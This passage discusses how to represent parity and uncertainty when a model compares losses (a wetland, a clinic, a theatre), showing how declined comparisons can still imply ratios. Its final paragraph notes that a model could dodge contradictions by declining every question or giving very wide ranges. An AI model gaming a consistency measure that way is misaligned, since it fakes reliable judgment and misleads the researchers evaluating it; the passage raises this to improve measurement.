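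If each outcome had its own range instead, a wetland and a slightly better one would have almost the same range. QURI's tables avoid this problem. Chang argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that ranges can't represent options on a par, so ranges may be better for representing uncertainty than for representing parity.

A model that gives "no answer" to one comparison can still imply a ratio through its other answers. Suppose it gives no answer when comparing the wetland with the clinic, but rates losing the clinic as 3 times as bad as losing the theatre, and losing the wetland as 5 times as bad as losing the theatre. Those ratings imply that losing the wetland is 5/3 times as bad as losing the clinic. To be consistent, a model that treats those two losses as having no common unit must also decline to give at least one of the other ratios. It could still rank both losses as worse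 than losing the theatre.

A model could also avoid every contradiction by declining every question or giving very wide ranges. Researchers who allow these answers should therefore report how often the model declined and how wide its ranges were, along with its consistency score.
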